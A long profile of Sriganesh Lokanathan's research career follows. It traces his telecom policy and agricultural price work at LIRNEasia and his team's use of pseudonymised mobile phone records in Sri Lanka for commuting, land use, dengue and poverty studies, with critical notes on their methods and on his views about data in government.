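# Sriganesh Lokanathan: from LIRNEasia's big data research to UN Global Pulse

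## Education and early work, from staff pages and profiles

Sriganesh Lokanathan is a computer scientist and public policy specialist. From 2012 he helped set up, and then led, research on big data for development at LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo that studies information and communication technology policy across Asia. This research field uses large datasets, often by-products of commercial services, to inform public policy in poorer countries. He later joined Pulse Lab Jakarta, a data innovation lab of the United Nations and the Government of Indonesia. In several settings he met the problem that governments know little about the people they plan for, while private companies often know a good deal about them.

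The dataset most closely associated with Lokanathan is the call detail record, which a mobile operator logs for each call or message, including its time and the cell tower used. LIRNEasia worked with pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names and phone numbers but still allow researchers to link one person's records. According to *Sri Lankan expert at forefront of big data for development* (2018), in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT, Lokanathan negotiated access to these records with Rohan Samarajiva, LIRNEasia's founding chair.

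Samarajiva shaped much of Lokanathan's work before that. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Rohan Samarajiva*, he headed telecommunications regulation in Sri Lanka in 1998 and 1999, and was previously a professor of communication and public policy at Ohio State University. He was LIRNEasia's chief executive for its first eight years, from 2004. Telecom regulation was the natural first subject for LIRNEasia under his leadership, and a good deal of Lokanathan's early project work there dealt with it.

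### Degrees, software work and arrival at LIRNEasia

Lokanathan earned his first degree, in computer science, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later a master's in public policy from the Lee Kuan Yew School at the National University of Singapore. LIRNEasia's staff page, *Sriganesh Lokanathan*, lists both degrees and his earlier work as a consultant and software architect at technology companies in Sri Lanka and the United States. The page includes no company names or dates.

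Speaker biographies from the UN Statistics Division and the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, list the same degrees in nearly the same words. Such biographies normally come from the person or the employer, so these two are best treated as one source. They are good evidence of the degrees and posts Lokanathan held, but weak evidence of the work's impact.

No profile gives the date Lokanathan joined LIRNEasia. The earliest dated post on his author page, *Sriganesh Lokanathan*, is from 20 December 2005 and announces the results of the organisation's first year of research. He was very likely there by the end of 2005, although a byline on an old web post doesn't prove it.

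Lokanathan trained as an engineer, worked in software, and studied policy for his master's degree only once he was already doing policy research. According to an undated post in LIRNEasia's *Sriganesh Lokanathan Archives*, he was a senior researcher at LIRNEasia and in his second year at the Lee Kuan Yew School, on a full scholarship, when another researcher, Tahani Iqbal, was leaving for the same school.

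### Telecommunications in Afghanistan and Bangladesh

Early in 2009 Lokanathan went to Afghanistan to find out how well the country regulated its phone companies. Mobile service there had grown from almost nothing in 2002 to about 26 SIM cards per 100 people by the end of 2008, and little data existed on how the sector worked. His report, *Telecom Regulatory and Policy Environment in Afghanistan*, uses a survey that LIRNEasia had already run in other Asian countries. Senior people rated regulation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including market entry, interconnection between networks and quality of service. They came from three groups: operators and their suppliers, outside observers such as consultants and lawyers, and people who represent the wider public, such as journalists.

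The method calls for at least 15 answers from each group. Lokanathan got 15 in total and counted 11 of them, with seven from the first group, three from the second and one from the third. Because each group carries equal weight, the one person in the third group accounted for about a third of the result.

He acknowledged the study's weakness, which was that the regulator had introduced him by official letter to nearly everyone he spoke to, and operators thought the study was the regulator's own. He excluded two questionnaires that gave full marks on every dimension, because both respondents had been far more critical in conversation and had worried about how the regulator would react. The average score was 3.11, with market entry highest at 4.4 and the rules on universal service (bringing phones to unprofitable areas) lowest at 2.3. With 11 respondents, these scores are very weak evidence.

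The legal analysis is stronger because it does not depend on the scores. Afghanistan's 2005 telecom act applied most of its competition rules, including those on predatory pricing, only to operators with "significant market power", which it defined as 40% of a market's revenue. None of the four mobile operators had that much, so those rules applied to no one. The mobile operators had also been paying 2.5% of their net revenue into a universal service fund since 2003, but the procedures for spending the money did not appear until October 2008. Lokanathan recommended a competition policy covering every operator and more training for the regulator's staff. LIRNEasia returned to Afghanistan for a wider review of the sector in 2011–12, according to a post in its *Afghanistan Archives*.

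The International Growth Centre (IGC) profile *Sriganesh Lokanathan* says he was involved in drafting Bangladesh's "new" policy on international long-distance services, which sets out who may carry calls into and out of the country. The profile does not identify which of two policies this was. The government approved the first in August 2007, as reported in The Financial Express' *Govt approves VoIP policy* (2007), and the ministry issued a second version, the *International Long Distance Telecommunication Services (ILDTS) Policy-2010*, in May 2010.

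Samarajiva advised the ministry from 2006 to 2009, which covers the first policy and much of the run-up to the second. But LIRNEasia's *Bangladesh opens international gateway* (2007) included criticism of the first version for shutting foreign companies and existing phone operators out of the new gateway licences while giving the state-owned incumbent its licences by default. Samarajiva was still objecting in February 2009. Global Voices' *Bangladesh international telecom policy* (2009) quotes him as arguing that Bangladesh could not control illegal call routing without cutting the charge for delivering calls from abroad. The 2010 revision therefore seems the more likely candidate, though governments do ignore their advisers, and LIRNEasia could have helped with a draft of the first policy and disliked the final version.

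### Tradenet and the price of vegetables

Lokanathan also led LIRNEasia's research on technology in farming, his most substantial work before 2012. It centred on Dambulla, the site of Sri Lanka's largest agricultural market, where small farmers sold perishable vegetables at prices they could not predict. In a 2011 talk, *Reliable Supply, Quality & Prices*, he showed that tomato prices in the same month differed widely from year to year, and that the highest and lowest prices on one day were 150% apart. An earlier LIRNEasia study had found that finding information, from the choice of crop to the final sale, made up about 11% of production costs for farmers near Dambulla. "There is an informational dimension to poverty," he told reporters, in Lanka Business Online's *Sri Lanka farmers seen reaping premium from mobile use* (2010).

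Work on the proposed remedy, a system for sharing market prices, began before Lokanathan was involved. In December 2003 The Sunday Times of Colombo reported an agreement to pilot it at the Dambulla market. Harsha de Silva, who became LIRNEasia's lead economist, started the project and kept it going with his own money, then handed it to LIRNEasia to run and study. It became a not-for-profit company, Govi Gnana Seva ("Farmer Knowledge Service"), whose staff collected wholesale prices at the markets. In December 2009 Dialog, the country's largest mobile operator, began delivering those prices to phones under the name Tradenet.

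Tradenet let farmers get prices by text message, through a menu on the phone, on the web or from a call centre, and only the call centre cost money. It also matched buyers with sellers. By October 2011 it had about 13,000 subscribers, some of whom had nothing to do with farming. The Indian services in Lokanathan's comparison were much larger, and one had 1.5 million subscribers two years earlier.

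Lokanathan, de Silva and a junior researcher, Iran Fernando, spent a year studying how the service affected farmers' livelihoods. Their chapter, "Price transparency in agricultural produce markets: Sri Lanka", appeared in *Strengthening Rural Livelihoods* (2011), a collection covering six projects, edited by David Grimshaw and Shalini Kala. Its premise was that supply and demand cannot balance efficiently unless prices are visible. A farmer who knows today's price can refuse a poor offer, and one who has followed prices for a season can plant a more profitable crop.

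The results seemed to support both ideas. The Sunday Times reported in 2010 that Tradenet users had earned a premium of 23.4% over average daily market prices and had moved into higher-value crops. According to Daily FT's *Low cost of ownership making mobile phones a poverty alleviator*, the benchmark was the average price at the Dambulla market. If beans averaged 100 rupees a kilo there on a given day, a Tradenet user would typically have sold them for about 123.

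That is a very large effect for a text message, and the message may not have caused all of it. An average market price combines good and bad produce. Lokanathan made this point himself in the 2011 talk, asking on one slide what quality a quoted tomato price refers to and answering "No idea!" If the farmers who used Tradenet grew better vegetables or were better at trading, they would have beaten the average without it. Separating these explanations requires comparing users with similar farmers who lacked the service, but the 23.4% figure, as the newspapers gave it, compares them with the market as a whole.

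Four of the book's six projects did use control groups. Nicholson (2012) notes in a review of *Strengthening Rural Livelihoods* that incomes are hard to measure and control groups are easily contaminated, difficulties the book itself raises. Contamination is a particular problem with prices, which travel by word of mouth. At Dambulla, a large screen above the stalls also showed traders current prices, according to Angela Pereira's story about LIRNEasia's work. Contamination would make a service look less useful than it is, the opposite of the bias feared from better farmers. The net effect is hard to judge, and neither Nicholson nor The Sunday Times gives the number of farmers in the study.

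*Impact of SMS-based agricultural information on Indian farmers* (2011) reports a stronger test of the same idea, a randomised experiment with Reuters Market Light. This commercial service sent farmers in the Indian state of Maharashtra prices, weather forecasts and crop advice. J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers* gives the sample as 933 farmers in 100 villages. The researchers found no statistically significant average effect on the prices farmers received or on how likely they were to change crop varieties. They found some signs that farmers changed where they sold and graded their crops more, but these effects were small. Tradenet served different crops in a different kind of market, so the Indian result does not refute the Sri Lankan one, though it does make 23.4% look more like an upper bound than a typical gain.

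The evaluators of the price service included de Silva, who had founded it, and Lokanathan, who according to the IGC profile had run it. The same profile describes it as the main source of agricultural commodity prices in Sri Lanka, a claim that needs confirmation from someone without a stake in the service.

In a later post in LIRNEasia's *Inclusive Agriculture*, the writer judged the project a success by many criteria because a mobile operator had taken it up and government bodies reused its data. But it had "yet to succeed" by the writer's own demanding criteria, which were that less unsold produce should leave the wholesale markets as waste at the end of the day and that prices in neighbouring markets should converge.

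By 2011 Lokanathan was arguing that price information alone would not be enough. He gave the example of a castor seed buying centre in Gujarat. An auctioneer at the ordinary market nearby judged seed by eye, but the centre tested it with a sieve and a measuring container, quoted a daily price for one defined quality and applied published discounts to anything worse. Price messages then gave farmers definite information, and better seed earned more. He also wanted government, or an agent of government, to collect basic market prices and release them to any company that wanted to build a service on them, because farmers had little reason to trust figures that each provider gathered for itself.

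### The change of subject in 2012

Much of his work in 2012 was still about farming. That year he and Nilusha Kapugama published *Smallholders and Micro-enterprises in Agriculture*, a survey-based report on what information small farmers needed and how they found it. In April they spoke at a workshop in Bangkok that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization helped to run, and in July LIRNEasia held an event in Islamabad on what telecommunications could do for agriculture.

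By then, LIRNEasia was planning its research for 2012 to 2014, which included using big data to answer social science questions. It sent Lokanathan to a summer school at Middlesex University in Britain on visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive graphics to help people find patterns in large datasets. The US Department of Homeland Security and the British Home Office funded the school.

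Lokanathan told Daily FT in 2018 that big data was a "complete unknown" to him when LIRNEasia decided to try it, and that "there was no natural trajectory" to it from agriculture. LIRNEasia had seen other parts of the world use such data for development and wanted to know whether it could do the same. The subject suited Lokanathan, who had degrees in computer science and public policy. LIRNEasia's researchers met on 20 and 21 December 2012 to plan the next round of work. The programme Lokanathan posted included sessions on telecommunications, electricity and government services, and he took the seventh session, "Big Data for Development".

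## Research with mobile phone records in Sri Lanka, 2012 to 2019

### Access, money and people

Lokanathan and Samarajiva needed several competing phone companies to share their records. In *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Development in Sri Lanka*, Lokanathan (2013) told an ITU symposium in Mexico City that getting the chief executives to agree was the easy part. Meetings followed with each company's lawyers, marketing staff, business analysts and network engineers, who worried that commercial secrets would get out and that the regulator might object. By December 2013, operators with a combined total of about 10 million subscribers, equal to roughly half of Sri Lanka's population, had given LIRNEasia access to records of calls, text messages, internet sessions and airtime top-ups.

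According to Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning*, the non-disclosure agreements carried substantial financial penalties. The operators pseudonymised the records on their own premises and kept the keys to the codes. LIRNEasia merged the datasets before analysing them, which made it harder to infer anything about an individual company from the published results. Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues doubted that other organisations would get the same terms, because LIRNEasia had been dealing with these operators for more than a decade. That also means few outsiders could get the data to check the results.

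Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) paid for most of the work, from the exploratory phase that began in 2012 through a second grant that ended in December 2017. Samarajiva led the project under the second grant and Lokanathan led the big data team. Danaja Maldeniya worked mainly on transport, Kaushalya Madhawa on land use and Lasantha Fernando on disease. Gabriel Kreindler and Yuhei Miyauchi, both research fellows, studied urban economic activity. The University of Moratuwa, near Colombo, contributed the computer scientist Shehan Perera and the transport specialist Amal Kumarage. Joshua Blumenstock, a data scientist at the University of Washington and later at Berkeley, collaborated from 2014.

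LIRNEasia found it hard to keep staff. In its final report to IDRC, *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Developmental Policy* (2017), it wrote that it expected a good researcher to stay for about two years and that four had already left for doctorates abroad. Lokanathan stayed throughout the project. He is usually the second author or later on its papers, which is consistent with a role arranging the data, supervising the analysis and presenting it to officials.

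### How phone records become a map of commuting

Call detail records locate a phone only when someone uses it, so Samarajiva, Lokanathan and their co-authors had to infer where people lived and worked. They first matched each tower to a divisional secretariat division, an administrative area within a district. For each SIM card, they then counted the days on which it was used in each division between 9 pm and 5 am, regardless of how many times it was used there that day. They treated the division with the most days as the SIM's home location, and repeated the count for 10 am to 3 pm to find its work location.

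Suppose that over three months a SIM appears at night in suburb A on 50 dates and in the city on 6. During working hours it appears in the city on 38 dates and in suburb A on 11. The method assigns it a home location in suburb A and a work location in the city. The next step is to count all such SIMs and scale the count up to the population. The numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

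| | Suburb A | Suburb B |
|---|---|---|
| Census population | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| SIMs with a home there | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, SIMs with a workplace in the city | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Residents per SIM | 2.5 | 5 |
| Estimated commuters | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Commuters according to a travel survey | 43,000 | 14,000 |

Suburb A sends four times as many commuters as suburb B in the raw SIM counts, and twice as many after scaling. The survey roughly confirms the scaled estimate for A but not for B, which could happen if phone owners in B are richer than their neighbours and more likely to have city jobs. Scaling corrects for how many people are missing from the records, but not for how they differ from the people who are in them.

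A second method estimates traffic by the hour without using home and workplace locations. Maldeniya (2014), in *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Transport Planning*, defined a trip as two consecutive uses of a phone at different towers, between 10 minutes and an hour apart. Adding up the trips gives an origin-destination matrix, a table of how many people moved from each place to every other place. The 10-minute minimum removes many cases in which a stationary phone switches between neighbouring towers, and the one-hour maximum reduces the chance that the person stopped somewhere on the way. Maldeniya acknowledged that a trip defined this way may be only part of a real journey.

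### Commuting and land use in Colombo

*The Potential of Mobile Network Big Data as a Tool* (Lokanathan, Kreindler and colleagues, 2016) is the group's main journal article on Colombo and appeared in a special issue of *Information Technologies & International Development*. Lokanathan is the first of its six authors. The Colombo figures below come from the 2015 paper on urban planning, on which he is the second of five authors.

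Commuters made up 47% of Colombo's daytime population, and commuters from ten neighbouring divisions alone made up 27% of it. Almost one in four residents of Sri Jayawardenepura Kotte, on the city's eastern edge, went into Colombo during the day. The origin-destination matrices showed that people along High Level Road, which runs from the city to the south-eastern suburbs, moved mostly towards Colombo between 7 and 8 am, about equally in both directions at midday, and mostly outwards between 7 and 8 pm.

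The study concluded that public transport needed two priority corridors rather than the one planners had already picked. It also found that the commuting data supported a larger metropolitan corporation than the one proposed in a 2011 cabinet paper, which would have covered about a million people. The larger corporation would take in all ten neighbours. The study gives its population as 2,036,855, but that total omits Moratuwa, one of the ten. With Moratuwa included, the total is 2.2 million.

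A more serious problem with the 47% is that the paper describes no scaling step, and its table suggests that there wasn't one. Each row gives a division's census population, the share of its residents who spend the day in Colombo, and the share of Colombo's daytime population that they make up. Those three numbers are enough to calculate the city's total daytime population, and every row should give roughly the same total. Colombo's own row gives about 905,000, while the row for Kesbewa, an outer suburb, gives 1.4 million. The most likely explanation is that the percentages count SIMs, and that the operators had fewer subscribers per resident in Kesbewa than in the city. If so, 47% is a little low and the true figure is probably about half. The broad finding still holds, but differences between suburbs partly reflect how many subscribers the operators had in each.

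The land-use analysis uses only the total activity at each tower, so it avoids the problem of locating individuals. Phone use in commercial areas peaks around midday and drops at weekends, while in residential areas it peaks at about 7 pm and hardly changes from day to day. The team reduced each tower's weekly pattern to 15 numbers that kept 95% of the variation, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the towers into commercial, residential and mixed. Commercial activity had spread well beyond the zones in the city's 1985 and 2020 master plans. This finding would help an official decide where to send an inspector, though the records can't show what kind of business is there.

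The 2015 paper reports that its population "hot spots" correlated with a conventional transport survey costing over $300,000, but it doesn't give the strength of the correlation. LIRNEasia's later report to IDRC includes a more precise test, which compared the number of SIMs with an inferred home in each division against the census. The original method accounted for 59% of the variation in population between divisions and a revised one for 77%. A model that allowed for heavier phone use in dense areas explained 93% of the variation in population density. These are good results for homes, but they don't test the inferred workplaces, because the census comparison covers only where people live.

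Jeewanthi, Kumarage and Lokanathan (2018), in *Understanding Travel Behavior from Call Detail Records*, tested both together. They compared three months of records for about 1,000 randomly chosen SIMs with a survey of 35,000 households in Western Province, which includes Colombo. Among the phone users, 26% had both home and work in the province, against 27.9% in the survey. These figures are very close, but the 26% is 58 people out of 223, so chance alone could move it by about six percentage points either way. The researchers had also dropped users with irregular records, and they note that shift workers, salespeople and others without a fixed routine don't fit the method's assumptions.

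The same paper describes an error that more data won't remove by itself. When a tower is busy, the network hands some phones to a neighbouring tower, so a person sitting at home appears to move. Call records are also sparse, and the 2015 paper describes them as "arguably not the best source" for a person's location at a given moment. The signals that phones send to towers even when not in use would be a better source, but operators don't routinely keep them. The researchers instead combined several months of call records, which works for regular habits such as commuting but much less well for crowds. Maldeniya had presented maps of where people gathered in Colombo in 2014, but by 2017 LIRNEasia had concluded that its records were too sparse at the individual level to study gatherings well.

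### The expressway, dengue and poverty

In October 2013 the government opened a 25.8-kilometre toll road from Colombo to the international airport near Negombo, at a cost of nearly $321 million. The phone records happened to cover the months before and after the opening, and Blumenstock, Maldeniya and Lokanathan (2017) used them in *Understanding the Impact of Urban Infrastructure* to measure what changed. The International Growth Centre and a programme run by the research institute IZA and Britain's aid department funded the study.

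The data covered about 9 million subscribers of one operator from August to November 2013. The researchers counted a trip when a phone appeared within 10 kilometres of one city's centre and next within 10 kilometres of the other's on the same day. To work out which of three roads a traveller had taken, they looked at the towers in between, some of which served only one road. They compared each road before and after the opening, allowing for the day of the week and existing trends.

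The number of trips rose by about 6%, from 26,684 to 28,347 a day. Median travel time fell by 7.6 minutes on the old main road and by 25.6 minutes for trips assigned to the toll road, but hardly changed on the coastal road. The old road's figure is easier to interpret, because the algorithm had assigned about 2,000 trips a day to the toll road before it opened. The toll road's "before" times therefore come from people who were driving elsewhere. The authors acknowledge these errors and argue that, if anything, they make the estimated growth in toll-road traffic too low.

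They also tested other ways of assigning roads, a wider 20-kilometre boundary, and a sample limited to the most active fifth of users. The last check matters because the median subscriber made only seven calls or data connections a day, and a journey looks much longer than it was if the person last phoned an hour before leaving. Travel on the toll road was still faster, by roughly 15% among the most active users.

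There is good evidence that the road saved time at first, but the evidence on almost everything else, including an increase in trips, is weak. The published paper finds a modest but statistically significant rise in the number of trips, while LIRNEasia's report to IDRC, using records from the same four months, calls the change "insignificant". The paper also counts 9.2 million trips over the period, although its daily averages add up to about 3.3 million. The data stop about a month after the opening, too early to show whether the faster road drew in enough new drivers to become congested again, as the paper says economic theory would predict.

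The team also used the movement data to study dengue. The mosquito that carries the virus flies less than a kilometre, so infected travellers account for much of its spread. Fernando, Perera, Lokanathan and others estimated how much time the residents of each health area spent in other areas, and combined this with weather and vegetation data to predict weekly cases. The work led to several papers in 2017. Lokanathan is third of six authors on the one for NetMob, a conference on mobile phone data, and last of seven on one for an engineering conference.

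In the early tests, adding movement data improved every model for which the team reported both versions. The gain was small in the model with the lowest error, whose typical weekly error fell from 6.46 cases to 6.24. The share of variation it explained rose from 35% to 40%. An extended analysis of 20 health areas explained 93%, but its typical error was 7.85 cases, no lower than in the early tests. Much of the jump in variation explained probably comes from pooling the areas, because some always have far more dengue than others and a model can account for those lasting differences. LIRNEasia gives no result for the 20 areas without the phone data, so one can't tell how much that data contributed. The team also points out that the case records give the place where a patient received treatment, which may be far from where the mosquito bit.

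The team first tried to map poverty by predicting poverty rates across the country from phone use, but the attempt failed. The best single measure, the average size of a user's top-ups, had a correlation of only −0.575 with poverty. Studies elsewhere had suggested that poor users top up often and in small amounts, but most people in Sri Lanka bought scratch cards in a few fixed values, which hid the pattern. LIRNEasia dropped this approach for the time being.

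Aparna Surendra, a graduate researcher, then led a second attempt, with Lokanathan as second of four authors on the 2017 conference paper. The paper covered the formerly war-torn north and compared phone use around each tower with 42 census measures of education, employment and housing. The number of people users called and the distance to those people correlated with several of the measures at between 0.40 and 0.75. Users' movements correlated more strongly, and a model combining all the phone data fit the census best. These results come from one region with an unusual recent history, and a government wanting to replace a survey with phone data would need to know how well a model built in the north works in the south.

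All this work relies on data that doesn't represent the whole population evenly. Blumenstock and colleagues note that phone owners in developing countries tend to be richer, better educated and more often male, and that the one operator whose data they used covered only about 55% of the population in the area they studied. They reply that earlier research found some measures of movement from phone data to be approximately right for whole populations. They accept that this doesn't settle the matter, and said they were looking for independent traffic data to check their estimates. For road traffic the bias may be tolerable, since people without phones use the same congested roads. It is a much bigger worry for poverty maps, because the poor people they are meant to locate are the most likely to be missing from the data.

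### What the planners did with it

One of the main projects of the government elected in 2015 was the Western Region Megapolis Plan, a master plan for transport, land use and infrastructure in the province that produces 45% of Sri Lanka's GDP. According to LIRNEasia, the planners invited Lokanathan to take part and used the team's findings on transport. The government's Urban Development Authority and an association of young planners held a workshop on the research on 4 December 2015, which Lokanathan described in a post at the time. The authority later asked for an analysis of commuting to and from Peliyagoda and Ragama, north of Colombo, and the team mapped where residents went and where incoming workers lived.

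These accounts all come from LIRNEasia or Lokanathan, and the report to IDRC carries a notice that it had not been peer-reviewed. There is little reason to doubt the dated workshop or the map made at an agency's request, since both are specific and easy to check. The report's claims about influence are less certain, because a grant recipient has reason to judge its own influence generously. It says that the agency used the Peliyagoda maps as "evidence for their planning process", and that government departments now often came to LIRNEasia first about big data. Showing that the records changed a decision would take evidence from the planners, such as a road or rail line they moved because of the records.

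The planners also had a survey of 35,000 households from 2013 and 2014, before the Megapolis work began, which Jeewanthi and her co-authors used for comparison. Maldeniya had compared his phone map with the survey's map of transport corridors to show that the two agreed. But agreement with a survey the government already has is more a reason to trust the phone data than to need it. The phone data's advantages are price, detail and the chance to repeat the exercise every month. The team used the detail, as with Peliyagoda, but monthly updating remained a promise, because none of the dated records in these studies is later than 2013. Even the paper that Jeewanthi and her co-authors presented in Mumbai in May 2019 has sample entries from July 2013.

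Facebook, Columbia University and the World Bank released free population maps of Sri Lanka at a higher resolution than data from mobile phone towers allowed. LIRNEasia acknowledged that these maps made some of its population estimates redundant.

### The lab in Dhaka

LIRNEasia tried to repeat the work in Bangladesh under the second IDRC grant but failed because it could not get access to the data. Soon after the project started, the country's mobile operators renewed their licences, and the new terms limited their freedom to share data. The Prime Minister's Office offered help with electricity records instead, but terrorist attacks delayed the negotiations. When work began, the team found that one of Dhaka's two power companies had 16 zonal offices, and some of their heads saw no point in spending staff time on extracting data.

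The result was the Data and Design Lab at the University of Dhaka, led by the computer scientist Moinul Zaber, who was also a research fellow at LIRNEasia. LIRNEasia helped set up the lab and trained its staff, and Lokanathan visited with two colleagues in February 2017. The lab produced a draft paper on whether electricity use can serve as a proxy for economic activity. It still had no phone records when the grant ended, and LIRNEasia admitted to "some doubt about the future of big data research in Bangladesh".

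Miyauchi (2017), in *Capturing Urban Mobility with Cell Phone Data*, used phone records from Dhaka to extract travel patterns in the city, checked the patterns against a random-sample travel survey and applied the method to the opening of a flyover. Miyauchi also co-wrote the Colombo article, but the Dhaka study was a separate project for the International Growth Centre.

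## Positions on data in government, from papers, talks and interviews

The lab in Dhaka could not get phone records from the companies that held them. Governments make decisions for everyone, but companies own the most detailed records, which cover only their customers. Most of Lokanathan's public positions concern this imbalance.

Lokanathan's April 2018 interview with Daily FT is the fullest account of his positions in his own words. He also made parts of the argument in a talk at the United Nations that month and in papers with colleagues. Samarajiva, his closest collaborator, wrote the most detailed defence of LIRNEasia's approach alone, and Lokanathan might have answered the critics differently.

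### People missing from the data

Lokanathan told Daily FT that he preferred to engage on marginalisation ahead of privacy, bias, ethics and competition. He uses the word to mean leaving people out of a dataset, and so out of decisions based on it. If better data is meant to improve public policy, he said, "then the public sector needs data about everyone", but a phone company's records describe only people who use phones.

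His example was Pakistan, where a LIRNEasia survey had recently found that 43% of people aged 15 to 65 did not own a mobile phone. Even if every operator in the country had handed over its records, these people would have had no phone of their own in them. "We need to understand how the data is created, to understand who is missing," he said.

Three years earlier, *Mobile Network Big Data for Development* (Lokanathan and Gunaratne, 2015) had a different emphasis. It began with the "almost ubiquitous use of mobile phones" and the chance to study behaviour on an unprecedented scale. Both statements can be true, since phones had reached most people but still missed a large minority. However, the earlier statement is a reason for analysts to obtain the data, while the later one is a reason to distrust it.

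*Using Behavioral Big Data for Public Purposes* (Samarajiva and Lokanathan, 2016) dealt with the risks of using behavioural data, the records that people's activities leave behind, such as calls and payments. According to LIRNEasia's extract from the executive summary, most discussion had been about drawing more citizens into "the sphere of control enabled by pervasive data collection". The report covered that worry, including the use of phone data to detect gatherings, but also exclusion from the data and redlining, the practice of denying loans or services to whole neighbourhoods.

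Lerman had already described exclusion as a harm in the Stanford Law Review symposium *Privacy and Big Data* (2013), writing of the "nonrandom, systemic omission of people who live on big data's margins". Samarajiva (2017), in *Big data for development for the Global South*, borrows Lerman's comparison between an office worker in Manhattan, who leaves digital records all day, and a part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who is paid in cash and has no phone or computer. Policies based on digital records will suit the office worker better.

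Samarajiva adds the case of Street Bump, an app from the City of Boston. A driver puts a phone in a holder, the phone's motion sensor detects potholes, and the city uses the results to schedule repairs. In a city where smartphones and cars are concentrated in the richer districts, the same system could concentrate repairs there as well.

Samarajiva argues that anyone who sees public policy as an imperfect but well-meant tool must count being invisible in the data as a loss, because invisible people miss out on the benefits of policy. He is replying to a serious argument against including everyone, which he takes from the scholar James Scott, who drew on anarchist writers. According to that argument, invisibility can protect people because a state cannot manipulate those it does not know about.

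That reply holds only if the government's intentions are good, and LIRNEasia's own work gives grounds for doubt. *Bulk Data* (Samarajiva and Perera-Gomez, 2018) describes how protesters in Kiev received text messages in January 2014 telling them that they were registered as participants in a mass riot. The mobile operators denied responsibility. The same draft credits Samarajiva and Lokanathan's 2016 report with the point that the techniques behind location-based services can also track groups. Lokanathan had therefore helped to write the warning before he called for data about everyone. He probably meant statistics that include everyone rather than a file on each person, which would make the two positions compatible.

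### The talk at UN headquarters

On 4 April 2018 Lokanathan spoke in New York at the Partnership Forum of the UN's Economic and Social Council. His panel was about big data and the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. The other speakers included Canada's chief statistician and Mastercard's chief data officer.

Sources differ on Lokanathan's main remark. A UN Global Pulse summary, reposted by LIRNEasia (2018), quotes him as saying, "You cannot fix what you cannot see." The UN's own record, *Delegates Exchange Views on Unleashing Private Sector Power to Solve Entrenched Inequalities*, attributes those words to Andrew Zolli of the satellite company Planet, who spoke on the panel before. According to that record, Lokanathan asked whether "you only fix what you see" and whether big data was showing the invisible.

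The UN record is the better source because it covers the speakers in order and accounts for both remarks. It also fits what Lokanathan told Daily FT. Zolli's line is an argument for collecting more data, and Lokanathan seems to have turned it into a warning about people the data misses.

IISD (2018), a policy institute that reported on the forum, recorded a more practical example: big data had helped the government send its limited number of experts to the roads that people used most. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but it has the same weakness as Street Bump, because phone data shows only which roads are busiest among phone users. Samarajiva's paper gives a partial answer, which is that ordinary mobile records cover many more people than smartphone data does, and that since every method has biases, one should know them and pick the method that suits the purpose. This answer works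 for deciding which busy road to inspect first, but it is much less convincing for deciding which village needs a road.

Lokanathan also called for public education because people generate the data and, in IISD's paraphrase, need to become more responsible about how they use services that collect it. He expected codes of conduct to develop according to citizens' needs.

### A complement to official statistics

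Lokanathan told Daily FT that big data should not replace traditional statistics, calling it "a good diagnostic tool that gives direction to the traditional data". Phone records are cheap to reanalyse and can show that something has changed in a particular place. A survey can then show what changed and for whom. His Pakistani example supports using both, because a survey was needed to count the people without phones.

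The 2016 report made a bolder claim, that governments had relied on national statistical offices in the 19th and 20th centuries and that the method of the 21st was big data analysis. It too said the new data would "supplement old methods", but added that the very low cost of each further analysis would let governments analyse data more often and even run policy experiments.

The Sustainable Development Goals were an obvious place to try this. In *The Big (data) Bang*, MacFeely, then at the UN's trade and development body, called filling in the goals' indicators a "herculean task" for which traditional sources appeared insufficient. Lokanathan worked on the problem with two LIRNEasia research managers, Thavisha Perera-Gomez and Shazna Zuhyle. *Leveraging Big Data to Support Measurement of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Perera-Gomez and Lokanathan, 2017) sets out possible uses of big data,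 and Perera-Gomez presented the paper at a conference in Yangon that September.

LIRNEasia's archive also lists a work by all three without its title. This is probably *Mapping big data solutions for the sustainable development goals* (2017), a draft in IDRC's digital library. The draft reviews how researchers had used big data to measure the goals and discusses how privacy, marginalisation and competition affect one another. It argues that poorer economies have digitised less of their activity, so some of their most relevant data sits with private companies. It calls development uses of new data "embryonic", a word also used in the UN record's summary of Lokanathan's remarks a year later.

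Stefan Schweinfest, director of the UN Statistics Division, made the best objection to these positions on Lokanathan's own panel in New York. "Data cannot be fireworks at one time," he said. Statisticians need the same measurement for 15 years to tell whether anything has improved. The series can break if a phone company changes its prices, loses customers or stops sharing data. LIRNEasia's phone studies, for example, kept using records from 2013. On the same panel, Lokanathan called for a move from concepts to systems that work at scale, which concedes much of Schweinfest's point.

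He had some opportunity to press these views on officials in Sri Lanka. By the end of 2017, according to LIRNEasia, he was an adviser to the Analytics Unit of the Ministry of National Policies and Economic Affairs and had joined the board of the country's first innovation lab. The UN Development Programme and Sri Lanka's science ministry sponsored the lab, called Citra Social Innovation Lab, according to his speaker profile for Les Rencontres Économiques, a French conference. Daily FT describes him as a member of Citra's advisory board, which suggests a smaller role than a seat on the board itself.

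By March 2018, Harsha de Silva, Lokanathan's co-author on the Tradenet study, was the state minister at National Policies. An advisory post there is therefore weaker evidence of Lokanathan's reputation than the same post in a ministry where he had no connections.

His role at the Department of Census and Statistics is less clear. LIRNEasia's staff page lists it only among bodies he had advised, mentored or served on committees for. An official from the department joined him on a panel in Singapore in May 2015. In July 2016 LIRNEasia arranged for Ayumi Arai, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, to lecture the department's senior staff on combining phone data with official statistics, and in June 2017 it ran a workshop for the department. These contacts gave him a chance to present his views, but they are not evidence that the department changed how it produces any statistic.

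### Partnerships for private data

Supporters of open data want governments to publish their data so that companies can plan better products. Lokanathan also wanted companies to share data with governments. In an October 2015 post on LIRNEasia's site, after a panel on "big and open data" in Colombo, he called the phrase a bit of a misnomer in Sri Lanka, because the country had no dataset that was both. Companies owned most of the large datasets, so the government would have to negotiate to use them.

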